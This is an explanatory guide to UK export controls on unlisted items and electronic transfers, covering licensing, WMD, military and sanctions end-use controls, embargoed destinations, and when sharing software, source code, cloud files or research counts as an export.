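# UK export controls on unlisted items and electronic transfers: software, chip designs and AI models

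## What are UK export controls, and who runs them?

UK export controls are laws that require people to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information out of the country. They cover military equipment and "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, the UK government's guidance for exporters, gives the example of an engineer at a British company who emails a partner firm abroad the instructions for making part of a military aero-engine. The email needs a licence, as a shipment of the part would, even though no goods cross a border. It passes through a server in a third country, but the licence has to cover only the country where the recipient is.

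### The law

UK export controls have three layers. The Export Control Act 2002 gives ministers the power to make orders controlling exports and transfers of technology. The UK government's *Export Control Order 2008* (2008) ("the 2008 Order"), in force since April 2009, contains most of the prohibitions on military items. Article 3 bars anyone from exporting military goods, or transferring military software or technology electronically, unless an exception or a licence applies. Article 4 does the same for a short list of dual-use items that the UK controls on its own account, but only for the destinations named in that list.

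The third layer is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), an EU law that Great Britain kept and amended after Brexit. Lawyers now call it the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation. Its Annex I lists dual-use items, from nuclear materials to electronics, computers and aerospace. Its definition of "export" expressly includes email and making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the UK. In Northern Ireland, the EU's newer dual-use law, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, applies instead.

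Before the 2002 Act, an exporter needed a licence to send controlled dual-use technology abroad, whether on paper or electronically. For military technology, only physical exports needed a licence, so a company that needed one to post a blueprint could fax it without one. *Guidance on the transfer abroad of controlled military technology and software* (2010), from the Export Control Organisation, which then handled licensing, calls this an anomaly. Ministers used the Act to remove it, and the change took effect on 1 May 2004.

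### Two routes to a licence requirement

The UK government's current overview for exporters, *UK strategic export controls*, describes two situations in which an exporter must apply for a licence. One is when the item is on a control list. The government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) compiles these lists: the military list, the dual-use lists, and shorter ones for firearms, radioactive sources and goods usable for torture or execution. The compilation has no legal force of its own, so the text of the legislation prevails in a dispute.

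Many of the dual-use entries come from agreements among supplier states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional arms and related technology. *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says that Wassenaar has effectively stalled on new dual-use listings since 2022, and that this has pushed the UK and the EU towards their own updates. That may be a little strong, since the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 40 agreed recommendations for revising the lists at the December 2025 Wassenaar meeting, though it doesn't break them down by type.

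In the other situation, the item is on no list, but an end-use control, also called a catch-all, can still require a licence because of what the item may be used for or who may use it. Broadly, these controls cover weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programmes, and military and certain other state users in countries under an arms embargo. Officials refused 508 individual licence applications in 2025. Among those refusals, the UK government counted 34 uses of the WMD control as a ground for refusal and 194 uses of the provisions that ministers added to the military control in 2022.

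Sanctions are a separate body of law with their own licences. End-use controls are also due to take effect under sanctions law on 13 May 2026, according to *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. An exporter who has cleared an item under the export control rules may therefore still need to check whether sanctions apply.

### The Export Control Joint Unit and its licences

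The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) runs the licensing system. It combines staff from the Department for Business and Trade, the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office and the Ministry of Defence. The business secretary decides whether to grant or refuse a licence, and the other two departments advise. The Foreign Office considers issues such as human rights, regional conflict and the UK's treaty obligations, while the Ministry of Defence considers whether someone might use the item against British or allied forces. Where relevant, the National Cyber Security Centre also advises on sensitive communications and computer technology, and the energy department advises on chemical and nuclear items.

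The advisers assess each application against eight published Strategic Export Licensing Criteria. Criterion 7, which covers the risk that an item will reach an undesirable user or be put to an undesirable use, is by far the most common reason for refusal, and officials cited it 437 times in 2025. It is also the most relevant criterion for exports of know-how, because it includes the risk of reverse engineering and "unintended technology transfer".

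On 27 April 2026 the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation took over from ECJU the licensing of sanctioned goods that are not otherwise under export control, as Global Sanctions' *UK issues notice to exporters on exports to sanctioned destinations* (2026) reported. ECJU still licenses everything that is under export control, including exports to sanctioned countries.

Licences are either individual or open, and they differ in how much the government examines in advance. A Standard Individual Export Licence names the items, the recipient and a maximum quantity, and usually lasts two years. An Open Individual Export Licence is also specific to one exporter, but it allows repeated shipments or transfers to the destinations it names, usually for five years. It suits a company whose engineers exchange files with an overseas partner every week. An Open General Export Licence is a standing permission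 that ECJU publishes for everyone. To use one, an exporter registers, checks that the item and destination qualify, and follows the conditions.

In 2025 exporters made 14,849 applications for standard individual licences and 444 for open individual ones, and registered 1,192 times for open general licences. These figures are a poor guide to relative trade volumes, because one registration can cover any number of exports. ECJU aims to decide 70% of standard applications within 20 working days. It decided 53% within that time on its new online system, which handled most of the standard applications.

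The government has been widening the open general route. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), in force since 25 June 2026, covers a wide range of listed dual-use items going to EU countries, the United States and elsewhere. Squire Patton Boggs point out that it also covers exports to South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay, which the comparable EU authorisation does not. Exports under open licences get less scrutiny beforehand, so ECJU's inspectors audit the licence holders' records afterwards. They also audit standard licences where the exporter makes electronic transfers, because emails don't pass through customs, where an officer could check them against the licence.

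Exporters are responsible for working out whether an item is on a list, which is not easy. Of the 15,010 decisions on standard applications in 2025, 2,865 (about 19%) were that the exporter needed no licence, though some of those applicants were presumably just being careful. ECJU has offered a service that classifies items on request, but a notice of 12 October 2026 in the UK government's *Notices to exporters* announced a temporary pause in it.

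### Goods, software and technology

The lists divide controlled items into goods, software and technology. Article 2 of the 2008 Order doesn't define "goods" separately, so the word seems to keep its ordinary sense of physical things. A storage device that holds military or dual-use software or technology also counts as military or dual-use goods. An engineer therefore needs a licence to carry the aero-engine file abroad on a USB stick, which is an export of goods, or to email it abroad, which is a transfer of technology.

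Article 2 defines software as any programme or microprogramme, or a set of them, that is "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A programme is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into executable form. A microprogramme is a sequence of more elementary instructions kept in special storage. The law also covers downloads, and the Export Control Organisation explained that the words "tangible medium" are there only to emphasise that software must be written down somewhere, not just be an idea in someone's head. Software may become intangible during a transfer, provided that the same software reappears in tangible form at the other end.

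"Technology" is harder, because it has three legal meanings. Which one applies depends on the rule in question.

| Where the definition applies | Link between the information and the item | Kind of item | Forms the information may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of the 2008 Order | Capable of use in connection with its development, production or use | Any goods | Open-ended; includes information in software and documents |
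| Schedules 2 and 3 to the 2008 Order (the military list and the UK's own dual-use list) | Specific, and necessary for its development, production or use | Goods or software | Open-ended; names source code |
| EU definition, used with Annex I | Specific, and necessary for its development, production or use | Goods | Technical data or technical assistance; source code not named |

The middle row matters most for anyone who writes software. The UK definition in the schedules is wider than the EU one because it covers information needed for "goods or software", while the EU text mentions only goods. A design document for a listed military program can therefore be technology under the UK wording even if it describes no physical object, but under the EU wording it would also have to be necessary for some goods. The difference is smaller in practice than the wording suggests because the lists also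 control software directly.

The UK definition also names source code, the human-readable form of a program, as a kind of information that can be technology. The military list is consistent with this, as a note to its software entry, ML21, refers readers to the technology entry, ML22, for source code. The list also names algorithms, which the UK's own dual-use list does not. Both lists of examples are expressly open-ended, so the omission probably changes little.

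The definition in the top row is much looser, because a great deal of information is *capable of use* in making something without being *necessary* for it. This matters mainly for the WMD controls, where the UK government describes the definition of technology as "very broad".

Development, production and use together cover most of an item's life. Development is every stage before production, from design research to testing prototypes. Production includes manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance. Use means operation, installation, maintenance, checking, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

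Even so, the words "specific" and "necessary" exclude a lot. In one of the UK government's examples, a company sends a foreign manufacturer drawings of the outer case of a military radio to find out whether it could make the case. The company needs a licence, even though the part is ordinary, because the case is specifically for that radio. In another example, a maker of controlled mass spectrometers sends marketing material to a trade fair abroad. It doesn't need a licence, because nothing in the material would help anyone build or run the instrument.

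Many list entries narrow the control further by covering only "required" technology, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that puts the item on the list. For example, an electronic converter might be listed because it works from −55 to 125 °C. If its maker uses the same production method for an ordinary converter, the method is not controlled. A method unique to the wide-temperature version is controlled, and stays controlled even if the maker later applies it to an unlisted product.

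### Who must comply, and the penalties

The controls apply to every person and organisation in the UK, generally regardless of nationality or where the technology came from. An engineer may hand controlled drawings to a foreign colleague in the same British office without a licence, unless the drawings are for WMD use outside the UK. But the colleague needs a licence to fly home with the drawings on a laptop. Similarly, an American employee who downloads his company's controlled files from the United States while working in Britain needs a UK licence to take them back.

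The controls apply to UK persons abroad only in limited cases, mainly transfers for WMD purposes. The Crown is exempt for military-list items that it owns.

Who counts as the exporter within a company is less clear. Under the regulation, the exporter of dual-use technology is whoever decides to send it or make it available, which will usually be the employer. The ban on military transfers applies to any "person", which on its face includes an engineer who sends the technology.

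Exporting a controlled item without the right licence is a crime. The UK government's overview lists the possible consequences as loss of licences, seizure of the items, a financial settlement, and conviction leading to a fine, a prison sentence or both. It doesn't give a maximum prison sentence, but in 2010 the Export Control Organisation said it was ten years for the most serious offences.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax and customs authority, investigates breaches, and independent prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Most cases end without going to court. In 2025 HMRC received 267 voluntary disclosures from exporters and sent 212 warning letters as a result. It also agreed four settlements, totalling about £4.3 million, with exporters who paid instead of having their cases referred to prosecutors. The annual report shows only two convictions from 2021 to 2025, both involving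 physical goods. EDM Limited received an £80,000 penalty in 2024 for exporting military training equipment to Qatar, and VWR International was fined £660 plus costs in 2022 for sending four kilograms of a controlled chemical to Pakistan.

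## When does an item that is on no control list need a licence?

Whether an end-use control applies to an unlisted item depends on what the exporter knows about the customer and what the government has told the exporter. A company may be free to send a program to one buyer but need a licence to send it to another. An exporter is "informed" if the government has told them that an item is or may be for a use of concern, and "aware" if they know this themselves. They have "grounds for suspecting" if they have reason to suspect it but don't know. Suspicion is enough to require a licence when the concern is nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but not when it is military use. The broadest part of the military control applies only to informed exporters.

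### Weapons of mass destruction

The basic rule, in Article 4 of the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation, applies whatever the destination. If the government informs an exporter that an unlisted dual-use item is or may be for WMD purposes, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The UK government's *Military End-Use Control*, a 2012 guide that officials have since withdrawn, quotes this duty.

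Article 6 of the 2008 Order adds suspicion as a trigger. A person with grounds for suspecting that an unlisted item is or may be for WMD purposes, even in part, may not export it or transfer it electronically unless they have made "all reasonable enquiries" about the proposed use and are satisfied that it has nothing to do with WMD.

Article 6 doesn't explain how much enquiry is reasonable, but the UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* advises exporters to consider what the item can do as well as what the customer says it is for, find out about every party to the deal, and keep records of their conclusions. Warning signs include a customer who turns down routine training, offers unusually good payment terms, or orders higher performance than the stated use needs. If a foreign institute ordered unlisted software for simulating chemical plants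 from a British company but wouldn't say what it planned to make, the company would probably have grounds for suspicion. A one-line assurance of civilian use would be unlikely to remove them.

Article 6, as worded, lets an exporter who has resolved the doubt about WMD use go ahead without contacting ECJU. The guidance is stricter and tells anyone who suspects such a use to notify ECJU and apply for a licence. Guidance can't change the law, but an exporter who relies on private enquiries risks up to ten years in prison if a court later finds those enquiries inadequate.

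"WMD purposes" is a broad term. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it covers activities from development and production to storage, detection and dissemination. For the missiles that deliver them, it covers only development, production, maintenance and storage. Because detection is included for weapons, software that identifies nerve agents could be for WMD purposes even if the customer wants it for defence. The guidance exempts items for UK emergency services, an exemption that would be unnecessary if the control didn't cover protective uses. It also warns about indirect help, such as supplying a civil space programme that may share work with a ballistic missile programme.

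When ECJU assesses an application, it considers whether the destination country has a WMD programme, how useful the item would be to that programme, and whether anyone in the transaction is of concern. Doubts about the customer's intentions can be enough for a refusal, even if the stated use is credible. Exporters can't use open general licences for anything under the WMD control.

### WMD-related help inside the UK, abroad and in person

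Most export controls apply only when something leaves the UK, but the WMD provisions also cover some transfers within it. Article 10 of the 2008 Order applies to a transfer of software or technology inside the country if the person making the transfer knows, or the government has told them, that someone may use the material outside the UK.

Article 11 applies to UK persons abroad, such as a British engineer in Dubai who emails designs to a third country. Article 12 covers transfers by non-electronic means, including speech, so an engineer who flies out and explains a process to a customer in person may need permission. By contrast, the bans on listed technology in Articles 3 and 4 cover only electronic transfers and physical exports.

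Article 19 controls technical assistance, meaning repair, development, testing, maintenance or any other technical service. A consultant who debugs a foreign customer's own code might provide technical assistance without transferring any technology. The article also covers agreeing to provide assistance and arranging for someone else to provide it. The UK government's annual report for 2025 records no decisions on WMD technical assistance licences, so licensing cases seem to be rare.

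These four articles apply only if the person is aware that the purpose is WMD, or the government has informed them that it is or may be. In its guidance, however, ECJU asks even people who only suspect a WMD purpose to apply for a licence in these cases too. The guidance does exempt general conversations about what equipment can do, as well as software and technology in the public domain.

### Military uses and military users

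The military control covers three situations. ECJU's guidance *Military end-use controls* (updated May 2026) calls them circumstances 1, 2 and 3.

Circumstance 1 covers unlisted items for military use in an embargoed destination. The item may be for use in something on the UK military list, for use in a plant that makes such things, or for producing, testing or maintaining them. ECJU gives the example of an exporter who supplies commercial spare parts knowing that the customer will use them to repair a military aircraft. Circumstance 2 covers parts for military items that were previously exported from the UK without a licence or in breach of one, and it applies to any destination. Both rules come from Article 4 of the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation. An exporter needs a licence if ECJU has informed them of the military use. An exporter who is aware of that use but has not been informed by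 ECJU must contact ECJU, which decides whether to require a licence.

Circumstance 3 is the enhanced military end-use control in Article 12A of the 2008 Order. It depends on who uses the item, whether or not the item goes into a weapon. The "relevant entities" are the armed forces, paramilitary forces, police, security services and intelligence services of an embargoed destination, and anyone who buys, researches, develops, produces or uses dual-use items on their behalf. The control can apply even when the exporter ships to a country that is not under embargo. ECJU gives the example of survey equipment sold to a distributor in a third country, who could install it on a ship operated by an embargoed destination's navy.

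The enhanced control applies only once ECJU has informed the exporter in writing. Knowing that the customer is an army doesn't by itself mean the exporter needs a licence under Article 12A, but ECJU recommends that exporters in that position seek advice and consider applying for one.

ECJU usually informs exporters by letter, either while it is considering a licence application or after customs officers have detained a shipment and asked for its opinion. Electronic transfers don't pass through customs, so an exporter who sends unlisted software this way and never contacts ECJU is presumably much less likely to receive a letter. Withdrawing the application after the letter arrives doesn't remove the licence requirement, which continues to apply to the same items and the same end user.

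Article 12B exempts medical goods for a country's civilian population, and consumer goods, software and technology that are "generally available to the public". To count as generally available, an item must be on sale from stock without restriction, and the buyer must be able to install it without substantial help from the supplier. An ordinary word processor qualifies, but a simulation package that the supplier's engineers have to configure probably doesn't. Software and technology in the public domain have a separate exemption.

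ECJU also says it will use the enhanced control only if an export could have a "relevant consequence". This test comes from the Schedule to the Export Control Act 2002 and does not appear in Article 12A. The consequences include threats to UK national security, internal repression, human rights abuses, breaches of the law of armed conflict, and terrorism or serious crime. ECJU needs to find only that the export is capable of having such a consequence, so the test excludes little beyond harmless sales to an army or police force.

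An exporter who is unsure about a customer can ask ECJU's End-User Advisory Service, which assesses only the named organisation, not the item to be sold. If ECJU has concerns, it sends a letter recommending a licence application. The letter doesn't count as informing the exporter, but it may affect whether the exporter is aware of a military use. ECJU completed 9,827 of these enquiries in 2025 and sent 1,085 letters of concern, about one for every nine enquiries.

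### What changed in 2022

Before 19 May 2022, the military control covered only circumstances 1 and 2. An exporter could sell an unlisted microscope to an embargoed country's army without a licence, as long as the army wasn't going to use it to make or maintain military equipment. Ministers then added the enhanced control and made China, including Hong Kong and Macao, an embargoed destination for the military control.

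The addition of China had the larger effect on refusals. Officials refused an average of 304 standard individual export licences a year from 2008 to 2024, but at least 500 in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) attributes the increase since 2022 mainly to China's addition. Officials still issued 622 standard licences for permanent exports to China in 2025, second only to the 637 for the United States.

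### A UK academic and a colleague abroad

ECJU's guidance describes an academic at a UK university who exchanges research with a colleague in an embargoed destination. The research is for civil vehicles, but the colleague also works on military applications of civil vehicle technology and could use the research for that work.

If the colleague does the military work on behalf of the armed forces, he is a relevant entity. Even so, if the research is on no control list, the enhanced control doesn't require the UK academic to get a licence until ECJU has informed her. She could ask the End-User Advisory Service about him or apply for a licence, but Article 12A doesn't require her to do either.

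Her knowledge could still matter under circumstance 1. If he tells her that he plans to use her data to develop an armoured vehicle, she is aware of a military use and must contact ECJU. Her duty is less clear if she knows only that he has separate military projects. The UK government's current guidance refers to items that "are or may be intended" for military use. Article 4, as quoted in the government's withdrawn guide, has a stricter requirement, which is awareness that they "are intended" for it.

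If ECJU informs her, she needs a licence before she sends him any more of the technology its letter covers. She could still send him published papers. If he visits Britain, the military control generally won't apply to work they do entirely within the country, but it could apply to files he emails abroad or takes home. If her concern were about WMD, she would have had to make enquiries as soon as she had grounds for suspicion.

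### Which destinations are embargoed?

A country is an embargoed destination if the UN or the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has imposed an arms embargo on it, or if it appears in Part 1 or 2 of Schedule 4 to the 2008 Order. In May 2026 there were 17: Belarus, the Central African Republic, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

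Regulations due to take effect on 1 December 2026 will move Haiti from Part 3 of Schedule 4 to Part 2, and the Central African Republic from Part 2 to Part 3, according to *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), an ECJU notice copied on the blog Mr. Sanctions. ECJU says the moves reflect the current scope of the two arms embargoes.

The moves probably have little effect on the military control. Haiti was already among the 17 destinations while it was in Part 3, presumably because of the UN arms embargo. By the same reasoning, the Central African Republic should remain one of the 17 while any UN embargo on it remains. A partial embargo seems to be enough, since the UK government's *Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026) describes the military control as covering countries under "a full or partial arms embargo". The moves matter more for people who arrange arms deals between two foreign countries,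 because the relevant ban, in Article 20, uses only the Schedule 4 list.

### The sanctions end-use control

The sanctions end-use control, in force since 13 May 2026, deals with diversion, where a buyer in a country under no sanctions passes goods on to a sanctioned country or person. Previously, officials who suspected diversion could warn the exporter, but the exporter could still go ahead. Now the government can tell the exporter that the shipment needs a licence, and exporting without one is then a crime. The new regulations amended 11 sanctions regimes, with a particular focus on evasion of the Russia sanctions, according to law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Sanctions and export control* (2026).

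In one of the UK government's examples, customs officers stop industrial cooling systems on their way to a distributor in Central Asia. Officials think the distributor is likely to send them on to a sanctioned Russian company, so they require a licence and then refuse it. In another, a trader gets the licence after giving clear evidence of how a Middle Eastern customer will use precision electronics.

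The control covers goods that are already subject to trade sanctions, and technology related to the export of those goods. Akin quote the Russian version, which uses similar words. If no goods are involved, sending an unlisted design file therefore seems to fall outside this control, though other sanctions rules may still prohibit it.

| Control | What triggers it | Destination | Use or user | Main exemptions |
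|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMD: exports and electronic transfers | Informed, aware or suspect | Any outside the UK | Any WMD purpose | Public-domain software and technology; UK emergency services |
| WMD: Articles 10 to 12 and 19 | Informed or aware | Mainly abroad, but includes transfers within the UK for use abroad | Any WMD purpose | Public-domain software and technology, under Articles 10 to 12 |
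| Military: circumstance 1 | Informed or aware | Embargoed | Making, maintaining or forming part of military-list items | None specific in ECJU's guidance |
| Military: circumstance 2 | Informed or aware | Any | Parts for military items unlawfully exported from the UK | None specific in ECJU's guidance |
| Enhanced military control | Informed only | Any, if the user serves an embargoed destination | Armed forces, police, security and intelligence services, and those working for them | Civilian medical goods; generally available consumer goods, software and technology; public-domain software and technology |
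| Sanctions control | Informed only | A country under no sanctions, with a risk of diversion | A sanctioned country or person | Items on the military or dual-use lists, which have their own controls |

### Refusals and waiting times

Refusals citing the enhanced military control fell from 447 in 2023 to 296 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Those citing the WMD control fell from 77 in 2023 to 33 in 2024, then stayed about level. The UK government counts refusals under circumstance 1 separately, with those for arms embargoes. These figures exclude cases in which ECJU informed an exporter and then granted the licence, so they understate how often it uses the controls. The fall since 2023 may mean that ECJU is objecting to fewer exports, or that exporters have stopped applying to supply customers they expect it to reject.

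Officials refused 3.6% of all standard applications in 2025 and 4.6% in 2024, including applications for listed items. Officials decided 91 appeals in 2025 and overturned four refusals.

On its new online system, ECJU completed 66% of standard applications within 20 working days in the first quarter of 2026, up from 53% in 2025 but short of its 70% target. It also aims to complete 99% within 60 working days, and completed 91% in 2025 and 92% in the first quarter of 2026. It has met the 99% target in only two years, 2014 and 2016. Applications under the military control can take longer than those for listed items, and ECJU warns that applications for highly sensitive destinations are likely to take well over 20 days.

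### Are the controls too unpredictable?

An exporter can sign a contract for an unlisted item and learn only afterwards that it needs a licence. Saleema Brohi, in *Goods exporters face stringent requirements under new compliance measures*, published by the law firm Knights, warns that the government could halt exports at short notice under the sanctions control. Akin expect some exporters to have shipments detained, at least in the short term. Officials don't currently accept applications under the sanctions control until they have told the exporter that it needs a licence. The enhanced military control is a little more predictable, because an exporter who is worried about a customer can apply in advance.

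The government argues that it needs to respond to particular risks as they arise. In the foreword to the 2025 annual report, Peter Kyle, Yvette Cooper and Dan Jarvis, the business, foreign and defence secretaries, wrote that export controls must stay "agile, evidence-based and capable of responding quickly". The government also presents the sanctions letters as a targeted measure that leaves most trade unaffected. If it listed every item that might help a foreign army, exporters would know in advance what needed a licence, but they would need licences for many harmless sales. Buyers could also order something just outside the list.

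This is a good argument for having a catch-all, but not for telling exporters late. ECJU has made the military control somewhat easier to anticipate by listing the kinds of item it most often controls, including quantum computing technology, semiconductor design and manufacturing equipment, materials analysis equipment and biotechnology. A company selling one of these to a Chinese university with military projects can reasonably expect a letter. But the list isn't exhaustive, and a favourable answer about a customer from the End-User Advisory Service doesn't rule out a later letter, because the service doesn't consider the item.

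## When does sharing software, source code or technical information count as an export?

Sharing controlled software or technology electronically counts as an export when someone in the UK sends it, or makes it available, to an intended recipient abroad. The intended recipient is the person meant to receive or open it, and the licence must cover the country where that person is at the time. The location of the servers and the recipient's nationality don't matter.

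ECJU sets out this rule in the UK government guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, dated 22 March 2021. The guidance still seems to be current, since Squire Patton Boggs' *Airbus Operations Limited*, from August 2026, relies on ECJU guidance of the same date. Most of it was not new even in 2021, according to *Updated UK guidance on export controls*, a briefing from the time by the law firm Fieldfisher.

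### Emails, calls and conversations

Under Article 2 of the 2008 Order, a transfer generally has to start in the UK and end abroad. An electronic transfer is one made by fax, telephone or other electronic media. A non-electronic transfer is any other disclosure, including an in-person conversation, apart from an export of goods. The bans on listed technology don't cover in-person conversations, so an engineer who explains a listed process face to face in Berlin doesn't need a licence unless the WMD controls apply.

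If she explains the same process by phone from Bristol, she probably does need one. ECJU's guidance quotes an old definition, which covered speech on a call only if the speaker read out part of a document or described it closely enough to have the same effect. Ministers changed the definition on 27 August 2009, and the UK government's 2008 Order now covers describing technology "orally over the telephone", whether or not there is a document. The assimilated Dual-Use Regulation has a similar rule, so it isn't safe to rely on the narrower wording in the guidance.

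Anyone who emails controlled technology has to find out where the recipient is before sending it. ECJU also warns companies that automatic forwarding may send a message to a colleague abroad while the intended recipient is away, or to foreign staff who check attachments for malware. Encrypting the message doesn't remove the need for a licence.

Sharing a screen that displays controlled technology is a transfer to every country where someone is watching. The organiser needs to know where each participant is during the call and keep a record of this. If a colleague abroad later watches a recording of the call, that needs a licence too.

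### Laptops and remote access

Taking controlled files abroad on a laptop needs a licence, even if the owner never shows them to anyone. Opening the files from abroad through the company intranet also needs one, because ECJU treats that as an electronic transfer to the country where they are opened.

In one of ECJU's cases, a company keeps activation tokens on its UK servers. The tokens switch on the encryption functions of its security equipment, and employees may need them while travelling. The company needs a licence for every country from which employees will access the tokens.

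### Cloud storage

In another case, a company uploads naval gun designs to servers in another country, but only employees in the UK can open them. The company doesn't need a licence, because all the intended recipients are in the UK. In a third case, a UK employee sends technology stored in Iceland to a recipient in South Africa, whose server is in Thailand. The employee needs a licence for South Africa only, even if neither person knows where the servers are.

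ECJU considers who controls access to the files as well as who has access. If a person abroad decides who can open them, ECJU treats the upload as a transfer to that person's country.

ECJU gives the example of a company that stores files with a cloud provider, protects them with encryption, access management or similar safeguards, and sometimes asks the provider's foreign staff to fix technical problems. The company doesn't need a licence, because those staff aren't the intended recipients of the technology. It would need one if it intended them to have access to the technology, or if a maintenance job or security test let them review it. The company remains responsible even if it lets the provider decide who gets access. ECJU doesn't explain what would happen if a company left its files unprotected and a foreign administrator read them without permission.

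The University of Cambridge lists uploading information to an overseas server as an export, with no exception for files that only people in the UK can open. This goes further than ECJU requires, but it may be easier for a university than tracking who can open each file.

Companies elsewhere in Europe have asked for rules like the UK's. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) recommended the cloud administrator example to the EU as a way to cut paperwork. Its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) went further, proposing that sending properly encrypted technology abroad should count as an export only once the intended recipient has decrypted and accessed it. The UK rule already gives much the same result for storage, but not for an encrypted email to a partner in Brazil, because the sender needs the licence before sending the message.

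### Software as a service

Customers increasingly use software on the supplier's servers without receiving a copy. ECJU gives the example of a company that offers controlled design software as a service on its intranet. The software is for active flight control systems, which automatically adjust an aircraft's controls. Using the software from abroad doesn't need a licence, but opening or downloading the results abroad may need one if they contain controlled technology.

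Suppose an engineer in Toronto enters data about a new aircraft and the software returns a design for its control system. If the design contains specific information necessary for developing a listed system, opening it in Toronto is a transfer of technology to Canada. Opening textbook results from a training exercise probably isn't such a transfer. The company has to consider what the software is likely to produce for each user, as well as the software's own classification under the lists.

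ECJU presumably exempts use of the software because the user never receives a copy, though it doesn't give its reason. But the Council of the European Union's regulation, as amended for Great Britain, counts "making available in an electronic form" as an export of software, and someone could argue that this includes remote use. DIGITALEUROPE wants the EU to state expressly that remote use isn't an export if the user can't access the underlying code. ECJU's example involves a company's own intranet, but its reasoning should apply to paying customers too, since the guidance treats all types of intranet and cloud service alike.

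### What is exempt?

Article 18 of the 2008 Order exempts several kinds of technology from the bans on listed items, including technology in the public domain, which is technology available with no restriction on passing it on apart from copyright. For example, if the maker of a military night-vision sight has put the user manual on its public website, it can post 200 printed copies to a foreign army without a licence. Material isn't in the public domain if readers need a password or membership, or if a supplier decides who may have it. A leaked classified document isn't in the public domain either.

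The exemptions also cover the minimum information needed for a patent application and the minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an unlisted item. For example, a notice on repairing an Airbus A350 is exempt if it contains only the information needed for that repair, even if it might also help someone repair a military aircraft.

Annex I to the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation has similar exemptions in its General Technology Note. The note also limits control to "required" technology, as in ECJU's example of the wide-temperature converter. The Nuclear Technology Note in *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009, Annex I* (2009) is stricter. It covers all technology "directly associated" with nuclear goods and has no exemption for patent applications.

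The General Software Note exempts dual-use software from control if it is in the public domain. It also exempts software on unrestricted retail sale that buyers can install without much help, but this second exemption doesn't cover information-security software such as encryption programs. For military items, Article 18 exempts only "technology" from the ban on listed items, so it is less clear whether a published military program in executable form is exempt.

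Most of these exemptions don't apply to the end-use controls. The public-domain exemption applies to some of those controls, but Article 18 doesn't mention Article 6, so an exporter who suspects a WMD purpose shouldn't assume that published material is exempt.

### Research before publication

Basic scientific research is also exempt, but the law and the guidance define it differently. Article 18 defines it as work done "principally" to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not "primarily" directed towards a practical aim. ECJU's guidance for universities, *Export controls applying to academic research*, requires the work to be "solely" to add to human knowledge and not to address a specific technical problem. The guidance also limits the exemption to dual-use technology, on the grounds that military technology always has a specific application. Article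 18 has no such limit. A physicist who studies how metals conduct electricity at low temperatures qualifies under both definitions. A materials scientist whose project is mostly theoretical but might improve a turbine blade could qualify under the law but not under the guidance.

A paper isn't in the public domain until it is published. Until then, the author needs a licence to send it to a peer reviewer abroad if it contains controlled technology and no other exemption applies. This requirement makes some sense, because the journal may reject the paper or the author may remove sensitive details before it appears. But it protects very little if the paper is published unchanged a few months later.

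Universities have questioned how officials interpret both exemptions. The University of Manchester's undated staff page *What can be exempt from export controls?* describes talks with the government about them. Universities had relied on a low "technology readiness level", on a scale that runs from basic principles to proven systems, to show that research was basic, but officials no longer found this satisfactory. ECJU's current guidance still lists levels 1 to 3 as a possible indicator. It also says that research is more likely to be basic if a journal article is its only intended output, so the peer-review rule should not apply to many papers.

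The government says it wants to prevent misuse, not to "restrict research, academic collaboration, or vet publication of scientific papers". Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 supports this by preventing ministers from making orders that restrict publication or ordinary scientific communication more than is necessary. However, neither the government's statement nor section 8 helps a researcher decide whether a project is basic research.

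### A source-code repository

Suppose a British company writes controlled source code for a dual-use navigation device and keeps it in a private repository on servers in Ireland. One developer works in Bristol and another in Bengaluru. A third normally works in Bristol but is visiting Singapore.

| What happens | Is it an export from the UK? | Country the licence must cover |
|---|---|---|
| The Bristol developer uploads code that only people in the UK can open | No | None |
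| The company gives the Bengaluru developer access | Yes | India |
| The travelling developer takes a copy on her laptop | Yes, as goods | Singapore |
| She takes no copy but opens the repository from her hotel | Yes, as an electronic transfer | Singapore |
| The hosting company's foreign staff maintain the servers | No, if the code is protected and they aren't meant to read it | None |
| The Bengaluru developer uploads code he wrote in India | No, but Indian export law may apply | None |

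The company should get the licence for India before it gives the developer access. ECJU calls this "advisable" where users need individual permission, but requires only that the licence be in place before anyone abroad opens the files. For dual-use items, that advice looks too lenient, because making the code available is itself an export under the regulation.

The company may not need a licence for everything in the repository. Code that it also uses in its unlisted products, such as a general tool for logging errors, is unlikely to be "required" technology. Separate entries in the lists control some software directly, so the company would have to check those too. It could then move the controlled code to a repository that only people in the UK can open, and give the Bengaluru developer the rest.

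If he needs the controlled part, the company could check whether the *Open general export licence (technology for dual-use items)* (2013), which covers electronic transfers, permits the code and the destination. If it doesn't, the company would have to apply for an individual licence. When a licence expires, the company has to cut off access from abroad until it has a new one.

Now suppose the company makes the repository public under an ordinary open-source licence. Conditions that rest on copyright don't keep code out of the public domain, so the company can share the published version with both developers without an export licence. Later versions that it keeps private are still controlled. If the company approved each user before allowing a download, the code wouldn't be in the public domain.

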